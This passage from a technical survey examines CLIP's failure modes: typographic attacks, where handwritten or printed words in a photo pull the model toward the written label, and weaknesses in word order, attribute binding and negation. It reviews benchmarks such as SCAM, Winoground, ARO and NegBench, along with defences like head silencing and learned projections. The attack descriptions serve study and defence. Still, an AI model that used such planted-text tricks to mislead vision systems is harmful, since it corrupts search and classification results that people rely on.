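Using example pictures avoids the need for a name. If a person selects them, they can help with both faults, because ten photographs of the bird contain nothing about lifting machines and photographs of cricket bats don't include the insect. Several competition systems retrieved their pictures automatically. *HKUST at SemEval-2023 Task 1* (2023) describes one that matched the phrase to a definition, used the expanded text to find pictures in public datasets, and compared both the text and these pictures with the ten candidate images. If the system matches the wrong definition, it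 will probably also retrieve pictures of the wrong sense, which will seem to confirm the mistake.

The winning English system also combined definitions with retrieved pictures, but it used a large CLIP model trained on different data. Its 23.5-point lead over plain CLIP therefore can't be credited to the pictures alone.

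## Written words inside the image

In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI photographed an apple with a paper label that read "iPod", and CLIP classified the picture as an iPod. They called this a typographic attack, in which writing in an image draws the model's answer towards the written word. Their paper, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, also described single neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name. Ordinary writing in photographs can cause the same error, and it caused 21 of the 232 sets of false matches in the ImageNet audit.

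The probe's wording caused the failure with "crane", but not this one. Anyone who saw the apple would reject "iPod" as a description of it, but the word is written in the picture, and a caption might well mention it.

### Why training rewards reading

Reading the text in images helps CLIP pick the right caption out of a training batch. Suppose a photograph of a market stall includes a sign with the word "peas", and its caption is "peas at the market". Several captions in the batch may describe markets, but probably only one mentions peas, so an encoder that can read the sign will find the right caption more often. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) suggests that such matches between written words and captions are common because products, signs and labels tend to carry the names of the things they accompany.

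CLIP's training pulls photographs of a sign reading "peas" and of a bowl of peas towards captions containing that word, so the written word and the object it names share a direction in the embedding space.

Materzyńska and colleagues tested for this overlap using only the image encoder. They rendered each class name as text on a white background, embedded the resulting picture, and matched photographs to these embeddings. This classified 10.58% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 0.1% for random guessing and 56.72% for ordinary text prompts. A picture of a written word is therefore embedded somewhat like photographs of what the word names, though the text prompt matches those photographs much better.

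CLIP can also read meaningless strings. Given a picture of random letters, it picked the matching text out of 20,000 candidates in 61.77% of cases, compared with 76.38% for real words. So an image embedding seems to encode at least two things about writing, its meaning and its spelling. A defence can remove the spelling without much harm to object recognition, but the meaning of a written word lies in the same direction in the embedding as the real object.

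### 1,162 photographs with a sticky note

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of this effect with real photographs. Nine people photographed everyday objects next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 object labels and 206 words. Each photograph also has two edited versions, one that hides the word under a patch of the note's colour and one that shows the same word in a printed font.

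The model chooses between two prompts, the object's name and the written word, each averaged over CLIP's usual templates, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Across 99 models, the handwritten word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points. The table shows accuracy for five of them.

| Image encoder | Training data | Word hidden | Handwritten word | Printed word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
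| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's | 99.14% | 40.14% | 26.61% |
| ViT-L/14 | CommonPool-XL | 99.48% | 74.68% | 68.56% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 98.71% | 69.16% | 52.28% |
| ViT-B/16, SigLIP | WebLI | 99.22% | 81.40% | 75.45% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 99.40% | 70.89% | 58.91% |

OpenAI's ViT-L/14 chose the written word more often than the object. Another model of the same size did far better, so size alone doesn't determine the effect.

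Westerhoff and colleagues also compared ten ViT-B/16 models trained on different collections, whose accuracy on images with handwritten words ranged from 68.39% to 91.82%. One trained on an unfiltered pool of web images reached 88.72%, while one trained on the part of that pool selected with CLIP's own scores reached only 71.15%. CLIP gives high scores to images whose visible text repeats the caption, so this filter probably keeps more of the pairs that teach a model to read text. But some of the robust models may be robust only because they recognize text poorly. The model trained on the large version of DataComp reached 80.10%, while the one trained on the extra-large version reached 68.39%.

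Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that words added to a photograph by computer have nearly the same effect as handwritten ones, which would justify the common practice of testing with computer-added text. For models with over 90% accuracy on the photographs without words, the two versions had the same outcome on about 85% of the images. But the computer-added words misled these models more often, on about 43% of the images compared with 31% for handwriting. Tests with computer-added text therefore indicate fairly well which images cause errors, but they overstate how often handwriting would cause them.

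The benchmark also always includes the written word among the possible answers. A classifier for clocks and watches has no prompt for "taxi", so the note would cause fewer errors there. In image search, the problem appears when someone searches for the written word and gets the clock.

The encoder's output still contains information about the clock. The largest version of LLaVA, which passes the output of a CLIP image encoder to a language model, got 84.85% of the handwritten cases right. Its encoder, a higher-resolution ViT-L/14 from OpenAI, got only 33.85% when used with text prompts. LLaVA receives vectors for the individual patches, while an ordinary text probe uses only the class token, so the question is how the writing comes to dominate that one vector.

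### Projecting the spelling out

Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove the influence of written words from CLIP's finished embedding before anyone had located the parts of the network responsible for it. They trained a matrix that reduces the embedding from 512 dimensions to 256 and applied it to both images and texts. Training moved the embedding of a photograph with added writing closer to the embeddings of the same photograph without the writing and of the object's name, and further from the embedding of the written string. A penalty kept the matrix close to an orthogonal projection, which discards some directions and leaves the others undistorted. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell to 12.89%.

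The projection reduced CLIP's ability to match a photograph to a real word written on it from 62.57% to 0.18%. Accuracy on photographs with added writing rose from 33.04% to 40.62%, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 56.72% to 50.37%. On these figures, the projection raises overall accuracy only if at least 46% of the images contain such writing.

After the projection, photographs with writing were still about ten points behind those without. Part of this gap may come from the shared meaning, which a projection can't remove without also damaging the recognition of real objects. Letters can also cover part of the object. The added strings were arbitrary words or nonsense rather than the names of competing classes, so these results aren't directly comparable with those on SCAM.

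### Late attention heads bring text to the class token

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for where in the network information about written words enters the class token. They printed wrong class names on photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer, they fitted one linear classifier to predict the object from the class token and another to predict the printed word. Accuracy for the object improved gradually across layers, while accuracy for the word stayed low through the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% for every model.

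The increases came from the attention layers, so Hufe and colleagues examined each attention head. They printed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured, for each head, the share of the class token's attention to image patches that went to the text strip. Most heads showed no preference for the strip. In ViT-B, the few heads with a clearly higher share were all in the second half of the network, and the word classifier began to improve only after the first of them.

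One of these heads usually paid more attention to the patches when printed words had been added to the image. Its attention was also high for some unedited photographs, which turned out to contain watermarks or copyright notices.

Hufe and colleagues tested whether these heads cause the errors by changing where the heads attend. A head can direct the class token's attention to the image patches or back to the class token itself. Forcing more attention back to the class token lowered the probability of the printed word, and forcing more onto the patches raised it. The heads therefore not only respond to text but also transfer it to the vector that a text probe uses.

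The Dyslexify defence stops selected attention heads from writing to the class token. It goes through the heads in order of their text score and selects a head only if silencing it improves accuracy on images with printed words. It stops before accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by one point, or after ten heads in a row that don't help. It selected 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B and at most about 10% of the heads in any model. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, accuracy rose by 16.7 to 22.1 points.

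### Scoring heads by what they pass on

Attention to a patch doesn't show what information a head takes from it. A head could attend to a sticky note and pass on only its colour. Two 2026 papers by the same group at the University of Virginia therefore score the information a head passes on as well as its attention.

Choose a direction in the space of a head's output. Let $a_j$ be the class token's attention to patch *j*, and $g_j$ the extent to which the vector from that patch points in the chosen direction. The head's output in this direction is $b=\sum_j a_jg_j$. The effect of slightly more attention to patch *j* is

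$$r_j=a_j\,(g_j-b)$$

where the change is in the raw attention score, before softmax. A patch has a positive effect if it contributes more than the weighted average.

Suppose a head gives attention of 0.5 to a text patch, 0.3 to an object patch and 0.2 to a background patch. If only the text patch points in the chosen direction, with $g=2$, then *b* is 1 and the text patch's effect is 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5. The other two effects are negative. If only the object patch points that way, with the same $g$, then *b* is 0.6, the object patch's effect is 0.3 × (2 − 0.6) = 0.42, and the text patch's effect is negative. Dyslexify's attention score would be 0.5 in both cases.

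The text score averages the positive effects over the text patches and over the other patches, then divides the first average by the sum of the two. It is 1 when only text patches have positive effects and 0 when only other patches do. Computing it for real images requires knowing where the text is, but not what the photographs show, so both papers add text along a border.

The papers differ in how they choose the directions. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) draw them at random, 16 for each dimension of the head's output, or 1,024 for a 64-dimensional head. No single direction needs to represent anything recognisable, because the head's score is an average over all of them. The whole selection takes under a minute per model.

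Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learn the directions instead. They train a model related to the sparse autoencoder on the last fifth of the layers. It predicts an attention layer's output from a few active units. Each unit can draw on only one head, so every unit belongs to a known head.

A second score, called the Clarity Score, needs no added text. It is the average cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the images that activate a unit most. The score is high for a unit that responds to Siamese cats, because those images are similar, and low for a unit that responds to writing, because book covers, labels and watermarks have little else in common. The method selects heads whose mean score is more than one standard deviation below their layer's average.

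The Clarity Score depends on variety in the words written in the test images. When the images contained only five different words, CLIP represented images with the same word similarly, and the score largely stopped predicting which attention heads mattered. Its rank correlation with the measured effect of silencing each head fell from 0.611 to 0.166 in ViT-B/16 and from 0.280 to zero in ViT-H/14.

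For the text score, the learned directions seem unnecessary. Ranking the heads directly predicted each head's effect slightly better, with rank correlations of 0.654 against 0.569 in ViT-B/16 and 0.403 against 0.350 in ViT-H/14. In ViT-B/16, scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking as real words. The selected heads therefore respond to the look of writing in general, which helps explain why one fixed set of heads can protect against many different words.

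After selecting the heads, both methods redirect all of the class token's attention in those heads from the patches to the class token itself. Neither method changes CLIP's weights.

### What the 46.9% refers to

The label-free paper's abstract reports an improvement of up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four benchmarks, with a loss of up to 1% on ordinary images. Both figures are in percentage points. The 46.9 comes from a single combination, ViT-H/14 on the Disentangling benchmark, where the Clarity Score method raised accuracy from 39.4% to 86.2% (the 0.1-point discrepancy is due to rounding). Because the benchmark has so few images, the 95% confidence interval for this gain is wide, from 39.4 to 54.4 points.

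The same method gained an average of 36.8 points across the five models on this benchmark, and 14.8 to 17.6 points on the other three. Both ways of selecting heads improved accuracy in all 20 combinations of model and benchmark.

The Disentangling dataset, collected by Materzyńska and colleagues, has 180 photographs covering 20 objects and 8 written words. The label-free paper's percentages are consistent with a test on 160 images, which would be the 20 × 8 photographs with writing. Its figures for the older defences are consistent with a test on all 180, so its comparison on this dataset probably uses different sets of images for different methods. The random-direction paper reports a gain of 36.1 points for ViT-H/14, and its figures are also consistent with 180 images. If the other 20 photographs have no misleading writing, including them makes this gain look smaller than it is.

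The 1% loss is also an average. With the Clarity Score, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 photographs fell by 1.0 point on average, but by 3.3 points for ViT-bigG/14, the largest model. With the text score, the average loss was 0.4 points and the largest loss was 0.7 points.

The choice of heads matters. Silencing the same number of late heads at random changed accuracy on the ImageNet-100 images with added text by between −5.1 and +7.9 points on average, depending on the model, and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 3.9 to 11.6 points. The Clarity Score selection beat the best of 20 random draws for every model, though by only 0.2 points for ViT-bigG/14.

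### Changing the prompt, the embedding or the heads

In the audit, true images outranked distractors that contained writing somewhat more often when the prompts were longer and used synonyms and several templates. Defense-Prefix, which Azuma and Matsui introduced in 2023, goes further by training part of the prompt. It learns one token to put before the class name so that images with misleading text still match the right prompt. Like a template, the token can help only if its effect differs between class names.

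A simplified model shows how the three kinds of defence differ. Let *c* stand for a clock, *t* for a taxi and *w* for the spelling of "taxi", all of length 1 and at right angles. Then the photograph with the note and the prompt for "taxi" are proportional to

$$x=c+\rho\,(t+w),\qquad p_{\text{taxi}}=t+\beta w$$

Here *ρ* is the strength of the writing in the image embedding, and *β* is the weight of the spelling in the prompt. The clock prompt is *c* plus its own spelling, which doesn't appear in the picture. Up to a common factor, the clock prompt scores 1 and the taxi prompt scores *ρ*(1 + *β*). With *ρ* = 0.8 and *β* = 0.5, the taxi prompt wins with a score of 1.2.

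A prompt that drops the spelling sets *β* to zero and lowers the taxi's score to 0.8. Projecting out *w* has the same effect. If *ρ* were 1.2, the taxi would still score highest after either change, because the meaning of the written word would remain. Silencing heads reduces *ρ*, so it can remove the meaning along with the spelling.

The measured results, though limited, agree with this ordering. The table gives averages over the same five models, all trained on LAION-2B. RTA-100 has 1,000 images with misleading words, and the second benchmark consists of ImageNet-100 photographs to which an image-editing model added signs, watermarks and other text.

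| Defence | RTA-100 | ImageNet-100, text added | ImageNet-100, unedited |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 55.1% | 57.7% | 81.5% |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6% | 70.1% | 81.4% |
| Dyslexify | 66.1% | 71.4% | 81.3% |
| text score, random directions | 71.7% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| text score, learned directions | 70.8% | 76.7% | 81.1% |
| Clarity Score | 69.9% | 75.3% | 80.5% |

The random directions did as well as the learned ones and took much less work. The table omits the projection because its published results are for a different model. The projection lost more than six points on ordinary images, far more than any method in the table, but it was trained and tested in 2022 on a much smaller model than most of those in the table.

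Some methods rank differently on individual datasets than they do on average. Hufe and colleagues found that on ViT-L/14, the learned prefix scored 82.78% on Disentangling and Dyslexify scored 60.56%, but Dyslexify scored higher on the two other sets of real photographs.

Another practical advantage of a learned prefix is that it doesn't change the image embeddings, so someone with a large stored collection can add it to one query and omit it from the next. Silencing heads changes the image encoder, so they would have to embed the whole collection again.

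Silencing heads has a smaller effect in systems that use the patch vectors. When Liu and colleagues silenced heads selected with random directions in seven larger vision-language models, average accuracy on questions about images with misleading text rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points.

### When the probe has to read

Some tasks never require a model to read the writing in an image. Hufe and colleagues printed misleading words on photographs of skin lesions and tested a medical model based on CLIP. On one set of melanoma images, the words lowered its accuracy from 84.10% to 62.10%, and Dyslexify, which reduces the model's ability to read, brought it back to 81.40%. Losing that ability does little harm here because skin lesions contain no text.

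A probe for a brand often depends on a name printed on the packaging, and a probe for "invoice" may have to tell one page of text from another. A probe for a stop sign can rely on the red octagon, but the word helps when the shape is partly hidden. The work on silencing heads did not test these probes.

Hufe and colleagues directly measured how much Dyslexify reduces CLIP's ability to read single words. They had CLIP match photographs of words to a list of candidates, and Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8.6 to 30.5 points, depending on the model and the list. ViT-B's accuracy fell from 55.53% to 25.03% on the shorter list. They recommend the Dyslexify models only where misleading text is a greater risk than the loss of reading. The label-free paper leaves this measurement to future work, so its reported loss of about one point measures only object recognition on ImageNet-100.

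Liu and colleagues also tried silencing a head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free photographs. This reduced the average loss on ordinary images to 0.2 or 0.3 points and kept most of the protection. But the trigger responds to writing, whether misleading or not. A photograph of a stop sign could set it off just as a clock with a note does, so a probe for "stop sign" could still be harmed despite the lower average loss on ImageNet-100.

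A simpler defence is to find the text and blur it before passing the image to CLIP. Hufe and colleagues tested this with an ordinary text detector. On ImageNet-100 with printed words, blurring gave higher accuracy than Dyslexify for all five models, by 1.7 to 10.8 points, and it changed accuracy on unedited photographs by less than 0.3 points. The detector has to run on every image, and the test used clear printed fonts, so it may miss handwriting more often. Blurring also removes the words that a brand or document probe needs, but one can store embeddings of both versions and compare "clock" with the blurred image and "invoice" with the original.

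## Word order, attributes and negation

A picture of a red cube and a blue sphere contains every colour and shape in the prompt "blue cube and red sphere", but the prompt pairs them wrongly. To reject that prompt, a probe has to match each colour to its object, which researchers call binding.

Suppose a text encoder gave each word a fixed vector and added the vectors up. Leaving out "and", both captions would then have the embedding

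$$t = v_{\text{red}}+v_{\text{cube}}+v_{\text{blue}}+v_{\text{sphere}}$$

because the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum. The two captions would have the same score for every image, whatever the image encoder had captured. An encoder that ignores order in this way is a bag-of-words model.

CLIP's text encoder isn't quite that simple, since reversing a compound noun changes its score. If the two captions have embeddings $t_1$ and $t_2$, both of length 1, CLIP's preference between them for an image *x* is

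$$x\cdot t_1-x\cdot t_2=x\cdot(t_1-t_2)$$

This is zero if the text encoder has lost the pairing, so that $t_1=t_2$. It is also zero if the image embedding has lost the pairing or stores it in a direction perpendicular to $t_1-t_2$. A tie between the captions doesn't show which of these has happened.

Words that fit both the matching image and a wrong one raise the wrong image's score. *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models* (2023) compared captions' scores with matching images and with deliberately similar wrong images, and the two distributions overlapped heavily. A food word that fitted both images raised the matching image's score by 0.042 and the wrong image's score by 0.050.

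### Winoground and ARO

The best-known early test is *Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022), which has 400 items, each with two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order. One item pairs "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" with "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". A model gets the text score for an item if it picks the right caption for each photograph, and the image score if it picks the right photograph for each caption. The group score requires both.

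| Measure | Guessing | CLIP ViT-B/32 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| text score | 25% | 30.75% | 89.50% |
| image score | 25% | 10.50% | 88.50% |
| group score | 16.67% | 8.00% | 85.50% |

The text and image scores each require two correct choices, so the chance level for each is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The group score requires both correct pairs to score higher than both wrong pairs. Of the 24 possible orders of the four scores, 4 meet this condition, so the chance level is 1/6.

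Nearly identical caption embeddings would explain why CLIP's image score is far below chance. For example, if the lightbulb captions score 0.31 and 0.30 with the first image, and 0.27 and 0.28 with the second, CLIP picks the right caption for each image. But it fails the image score because the first image scores higher with both captions. To pass, CLIP has to prefer a different image for each caption, and a small difference between the captions rarely outweighs a general difference between the images.

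In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) built a much larger benchmark called ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order). Two of its tests pair an image with a correct caption and a version with words swapped, so guessing gives 50%. CLIP scored 62% on 28,748 attribute cases, such as choosing "the crouched cat and the open door" over "the open cat and the crouched door". On the relation test, it averaged 61% for verbs and 56% for spatial terms.

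The other two tests set a caption against four shuffled versions of it, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Yuksekgonul and colleagues conclude that models have little or no preference for the correct order. That conclusion is too strong for CLIP, which a later study found to be 60% accurate on Flickr30k captions and 48% accurate on MS-COCO captions.

They also offer an explanation for CLIP's weakness. Few training batches contain both "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse", so knowing that a picture contains a horse, grass and eating is usually enough to pick the right caption. In their tests, shuffling the words of every caption, or cutting every image into nine patches and rearranging them, reduced retrieval accuracy only slightly. (The caption edits in the section on search queries did more damage.)

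NegCLIP is a version of CLIP trained further to make it more sensitive to word order. Its training batches include both images that resemble each other and captions whose words have been swapped, so the model can no longer identify the right caption without using word order.

### Problems with the benchmarks

Some Winoground items are hard for reasons unrelated to word order. Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, labelled all 400 items and found 38 where a decisive detail is small, blurred or otherwise hard to see. CLIP's group score on these was zero. Another 56 have unusual images, and 50 have unusual or awkward captions. Some need outside knowledge, such as which animals are cold-blooded. In some, the swapped words form an idiom or compound, as in "banana split".

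That left 171 items with none of these complications, and CLIP still did poorly on them, so the complications lower its total score but don't explain its failure. CLIP beat chance on all three scores only on the group with idioms and compounds, where the captions don't describe the same things in a new arrangement.

ARO has a different flaw. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that one can often find the right caption without looking at the image, because the wrong caption is implausible ("The grass is eating the horse") or ungrammatical (a shuffled caption). They took two language models, one that rates plausibility and one that rates grammar, and tested them on ten tasks from existing benchmarks, including ARO. On nine of these tasks, a text-only model beat the best of 17 CLIP models.

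This makes high scores on these tasks hard to interpret, but low scores are still evidence of a weakness, since CLIP did badly even with the extra clues. Winoground avoids this problem because each of its captions is right for one image and wrong for the other. A model that ignores the images would pick the same caption twice and get a text score of zero.

For their own benchmark, Hsieh and colleagues had ChatGPT write fluent, plausible wrong captions and checked these against the images by hand. They then removed examples until neither text-only model could distinguish the correct captions from the wrong ones. The benchmark has 7,512 examples. Some wrong captions swap two parts of the original, while others replace a word or add something. Only the swaps require binding, because a bag-of-words model can detect the new words in the others.

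### Binding is present in both kinds of embedding

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) tested the image and text embeddings separately in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. They used three datasets of computer-generated two-object scenes. CLEVR has simple coloured shapes, and PUG:SPAR has animals with different attributes. Because an object's attribute in PUG:SPAR depends on whether it is on the left or the right, they made a third dataset, PUG:SPARE, without that link.

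For each kind of object, they fitted one linear classifier to the image embeddings and another to the text embeddings. The classifier for cubes, for example, predicted the cube's colour in a scene with another coloured object. The test scenes used combinations absent from the training scenes. For comparison, they had CLIP choose between the correct caption and the swapped one in the usual way.

| Scenes | Classifier on images | Classifier on texts | Guessing an attribute | CLIP choosing between two captions |
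|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR | 96% | 100% | 12% | 58% |
| PUG:SPAR | 99% | 99% | 25% | 53% |
| PUG:SPARE | 95% | 100% | 12% | 50% |

Guessing gives 50% in the last column, so CLIP's own score hardly uses the pairing that both embeddings contain.

Beating random guessing is too easy a test of binding for these classifiers. An embedding that recorded "red" and "blue" but not which object had which colour would still narrow eight colours down to two, so a classifier could reach 50% without any binding. As a stricter baseline, Koishigarina and colleagues trained encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Classifiers on those encoders' embeddings reached 66% for images and 85% for texts. The 85% suggests that the baseline text embeddings still contained some binding information, but classifiers on CLIP's embeddings did clearly better for both images and texts.

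As the number of objects in the CLEVR scenes increased, the image classifiers' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60%, while the text classifiers' accuracy stayed above 80%.

Another experiment used scenes of green spheres and red cubes, with a single red sphere added to half of the scenes. The red sphere adds no new colour or shape, so a list of the colours and shapes in the scene would be the same with or without it. A linear classifier on the image embeddings detected it with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects, while CLIP with text prompts stayed at chance.

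Binding seems a more likely explanation than exact counts, which would also solve this task. In a scene with only green spheres and red cubes, there are as many red things as cubes, and a red sphere adds one more red thing. To solve the task by counting, the embedding would have to distinguish 18 red things from 17.

Captions with two counts require a model both to link each number to its noun and to count the objects in the image. One Winoground item contrasts "there are three people and two windows" with "there are two people and three windows". A sum of word vectors can't tell these apart, for the same reason as with the cube and the sphere. Even a probe that links "three" to "people" still has to tell three people from two in the image. When CLIP fails such an item, the score alone doesn't show which step went wrong. A test with one kind of object and different numbers would isolate counting,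 and adding a second kind would then show how much the need for binding lowers accuracy.

The text result appears to contradict Diwan and colleagues, but their low score for CLIP probably reflects how they fitted their classifiers more than what the embeddings contain. They tested whether a linear classifier could separate rewordings of one Winoground caption from rewordings of its partner. It separated them perfectly in only 3.5% of cases for CLIP, compared with over 80% for two other models. But they fitted a new classifier for each item, with at most about 20 rewordings per caption. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups of that size, even random ones. A non-linear classifier that they trained across all items beat chance by about ten points.

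### Lining up the two embeddings

If both embeddings contain the pairing but the score misses it, they must store it in different directions. Let *p* be the direction that stores it in image embeddings and *q* the one that stores it in text embeddings, at right angles to each other and to everything else. Write

$$x=u+\sigma\varepsilon p,\qquad t=w+\tau\varepsilon q$$

where *u* and *w* hold the rest of the content and *ε* is a small number. *σ* and *τ* are +1 for "red cube, blue sphere" and −1 for the swapped version. The ordinary score is $x\cdot t=u\cdot w$, which doesn't depend on the pairing. Now multiply the text embedding by the matrix $A=I+k\,pq^{\top}$, which copies whatever lies along *q* onto *p*:

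$$x\cdot At=u\cdot w+k\varepsilon^2\sigma\tau$$

The last term is positive when image and caption agree on the pairing and negative when they don't.

Koishigarina and colleagues learned such a matrix from examples. They started with the identity, which leaves embeddings unchanged, and trained the matrix to raise the scores of correct captions relative to swapped ones, keeping CLIP's weights fixed. Accuracy at choosing between two captions rose from 58% to 95% on CLEVR, from 53% to 97% on PUG:SPAR and from 50% to 94% on PUG:SPARE. The cosine similarity between the weights of the image classifiers and those of the text classifiers also rose, from 0.20 or less on all three datasets to between 0.65 and 0.78. This fits the explanation that the image and text directions had differed.

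The matrix recovered less on photographs. The table gives results for ViT-B/32, with one matrix trained on MS-COCO and another on CC3M, a set of three million captioned web images.

| Test | Guessing | CLIP | NegCLIP | Matrix, MS-COCO | Matrix, CC3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO, attributes | 50% | 63% | 71% | 69% | 68% |
| ARO, relations | 50% | 63% | 81% | 82% | 78% |
| ARO, word order in MS-COCO captions | 20% | 48% | 86% | 81% | 73% |
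| SugarCrepe, parts swapped | 50% | 62% | 75% | 74% | 68% |
| SugarCrepe, word replaced | 50% | 80% | 85% | 82% | 80% |

The gains are largest on the word-order test, but that test is also the most similar to the training, which used captions with shuffled nouns and adjectives. The swapped captions in SugarCrepe are a better guide. The CC3M matrix gained six points on them. The MS-COCO matrix gained twelve, probably in part because SugarCrepe's images and captions come from MS-COCO. The CC3M matrix had no effect on captions with replaced words, which don't require binding.

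The matrix trained on MS-COCO has 262,000 parameters and came close to the results of NegCLIP, which retrained all 151 million of CLIP's parameters. Like the learned prefix used against written words, the matrix leaves stored image embeddings unchanged. It slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary ImageNet and CIFAR classification.

So a text probe can fail even when the image embedding contains the information, because the phrase's vector doesn't point in the direction where the image encoder stores it. Rewording the prompt would be unlikely to help in these scenes, since the text embedding already contained the correct pairing. But Koishigarina and colleagues fitted their classifiers only to artificial scenes with a few objects and attributes, so it is less certain how much binding CLIP keeps for ordinary photographs.

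### Is a single shared space the problem?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that no amount of training could fix these failures. They set four requirements for a space in which images and texts are vectors of length 1 and the score is their cosine:

- Description: an image scores higher with the names of the objects it shows than with other names, and images of the same object are closer to each other than to images of other objects.
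- Binding: a red cube with a blue sphere has a different embedding from a blue cube with a red sphere.
- Spatial relations: images that differ in where an object is, or in how two objects stand to each other, have different embeddings.
- Negation: "not a dog" is further from "a dog" than any other text is, and two negated texts are closer to each other than the same texts without the negation.

They assume perfect encoders and a small world of clearly distinct objects, with no more objects than the space has dimensions. If the requirements conflict even there, they should also conflict in the real world. They claim in the abstract that no space can meet any two of the four requirements, but they argue only that description conflicts with each of the other three.

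Kang and colleagues argue that CLIP's image embeddings can fail to record which object has which colour. They start from the premise that the embedding of an image of two objects should be close to both objects' vectors and far from all others. They find that the best vector for this is the sum of the two, scaled to length 1. They then write the vector for a coloured object as the object's vector plus a multiple of the colour's. For colours that suit both objects equally well, this multiple is the same whichever object has the colour. Swapping the two objects' colours therefore leaves the sum unchanged, so the two images get identical embeddings.

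The weak point is the word "best". The description requirement says only that the right names must score higher than the wrong ones, which leaves room for a small extra component. Let *u* be their combined vector and *p* a direction at a right angle to all the objects and colours. Give the two pairings the embeddings

$$x_{\pm}=0.995\,u\pm0.1\,p$$

Each vector has length 1, and its cosine with any object or colour is only 0.5% lower than that of *u*, so the correct names still score highest. But the cosine between the vectors for the two pairings is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, so they are no longer identical. If the captions have the same two vectors, the correct caption scores 1 and the wrong one 0.98. Kang and colleagues say that their result holds under random disturbances, but *p* isn't random, because its sign depends on the pairing.

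The experiments point the same way. If the two pairings had identical embeddings, no classifier could have reached 96% on CLEVR. Kang and colleagues also say that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings can't give the space the missing properties, yet Koishigarina and colleagues' matrix does roughly that and raised accuracy to 95%. (Their score isn't strictly a cosine, since the matrix can change a text vector's length, but it still compares one vector per image with one vector per text.)

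The argument about negation has a similar gap. Kang and colleagues conclude that "not a dog" must be the exact opposite of "a dog". If so, two negated texts would be exactly as similar as the originals, because the two minus signs cancel, and this breaks the last requirement. But "furthest from" doesn't have to mean "exactly opposite". Let *d* and *c* be the vectors for "a dog" and "a cat", and let *g* be a direction that all images share, all at right angles. Set

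$$t_{\text{not dog}}=0.6\,g-0.8\,d,\qquad t_{\text{not cat}}=0.6\,g-0.8\,c$$

The text "not a dog" has a cosine of −0.8 with "a dog" and 0 with "a cat". The cosine between "not a dog" and "not a cat" is 0.36, compared with 0 between "a dog" and "a cat". Both requirements hold in this small case.

For spatial relations, Kang and colleagues again derive a contradiction from the assumption that position can change an embedding only slightly. CLIP is certainly weak at spatial relations. ViT-B/32 scored 47.0% and 47.1% on two sets of spatial questions where chance is 50%, and 31.9% on a third where chance is 25%. But either poor training or an impossible task could produce such low scores. Koishigarina and colleagues report that their matrix improved spatial results when they included spatial examples in its training.

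Kang and colleagues' remedy keeps a vector for every image patch and every word, computes all the cosines between them, and feeds the resulting grid to a small network. It scored 72.4%, 67.0% and 63.7% on the three spatial tests. Keeping more than one vector per image clearly helps, especially with positions, which is a good practical reason to do it even though the proof that a single vector can't work is flawed.

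### Negation

A sum of word vectors handles "no" and "not" badly because naming a thing raises the score of images that contain it. If CLIP gives little weight to "not", a search for "not a yellow coat" returns images of yellow coats.

In *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) introduced NegBench, which has about 79,000 examples in 18 variations. For its search task, they added a sentence such as "There is no dog in the image" to an ordinary caption and checked whether the right image was among the first five results. In its multiple-choice task, the model picks one of four descriptions of an image, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. Each description says that the image includes something, lacks something, or includes one thing but not another.

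CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 39.2% on the multiple-choice questions from MS-COCO. On questions from VOC2007, another photograph collection, CLIP got 82% right when the correct answer was an affirmative sentence and only 3% when it was a negated one.

The 3% is far below chance, so CLIP was making systematic errors. For a picture of a dog, the correct answer might be "This image does not include a cat", and one of the wrong answers "This image does not include a dog". A model that ignores "not" picks the sentence that mentions the dog. Alhamoud and colleagues found that most models often chose sentences that negate something visible in the image. Larger CLIP models did no better overall.

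Negation appears to do much less harm on the search task, where the score on MS-COCO fell from 54.8% to 48.0% when the captions included a negation. But the rest of the caption still describes the image, so CLIP can find it without understanding the added sentence. *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* (2026) makes this objection to retrieval measures in general, because their scores reflect both ordinary matching and an understanding of negation.

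Alhamoud and colleagues then trained CLIP further on CC12M, a set of about 10 million web images, with and without negated captions written by a language model. They also trained the fullest version on multiple-choice questions.

| Further training | Ordinary search | Search with negation | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| original captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
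| negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
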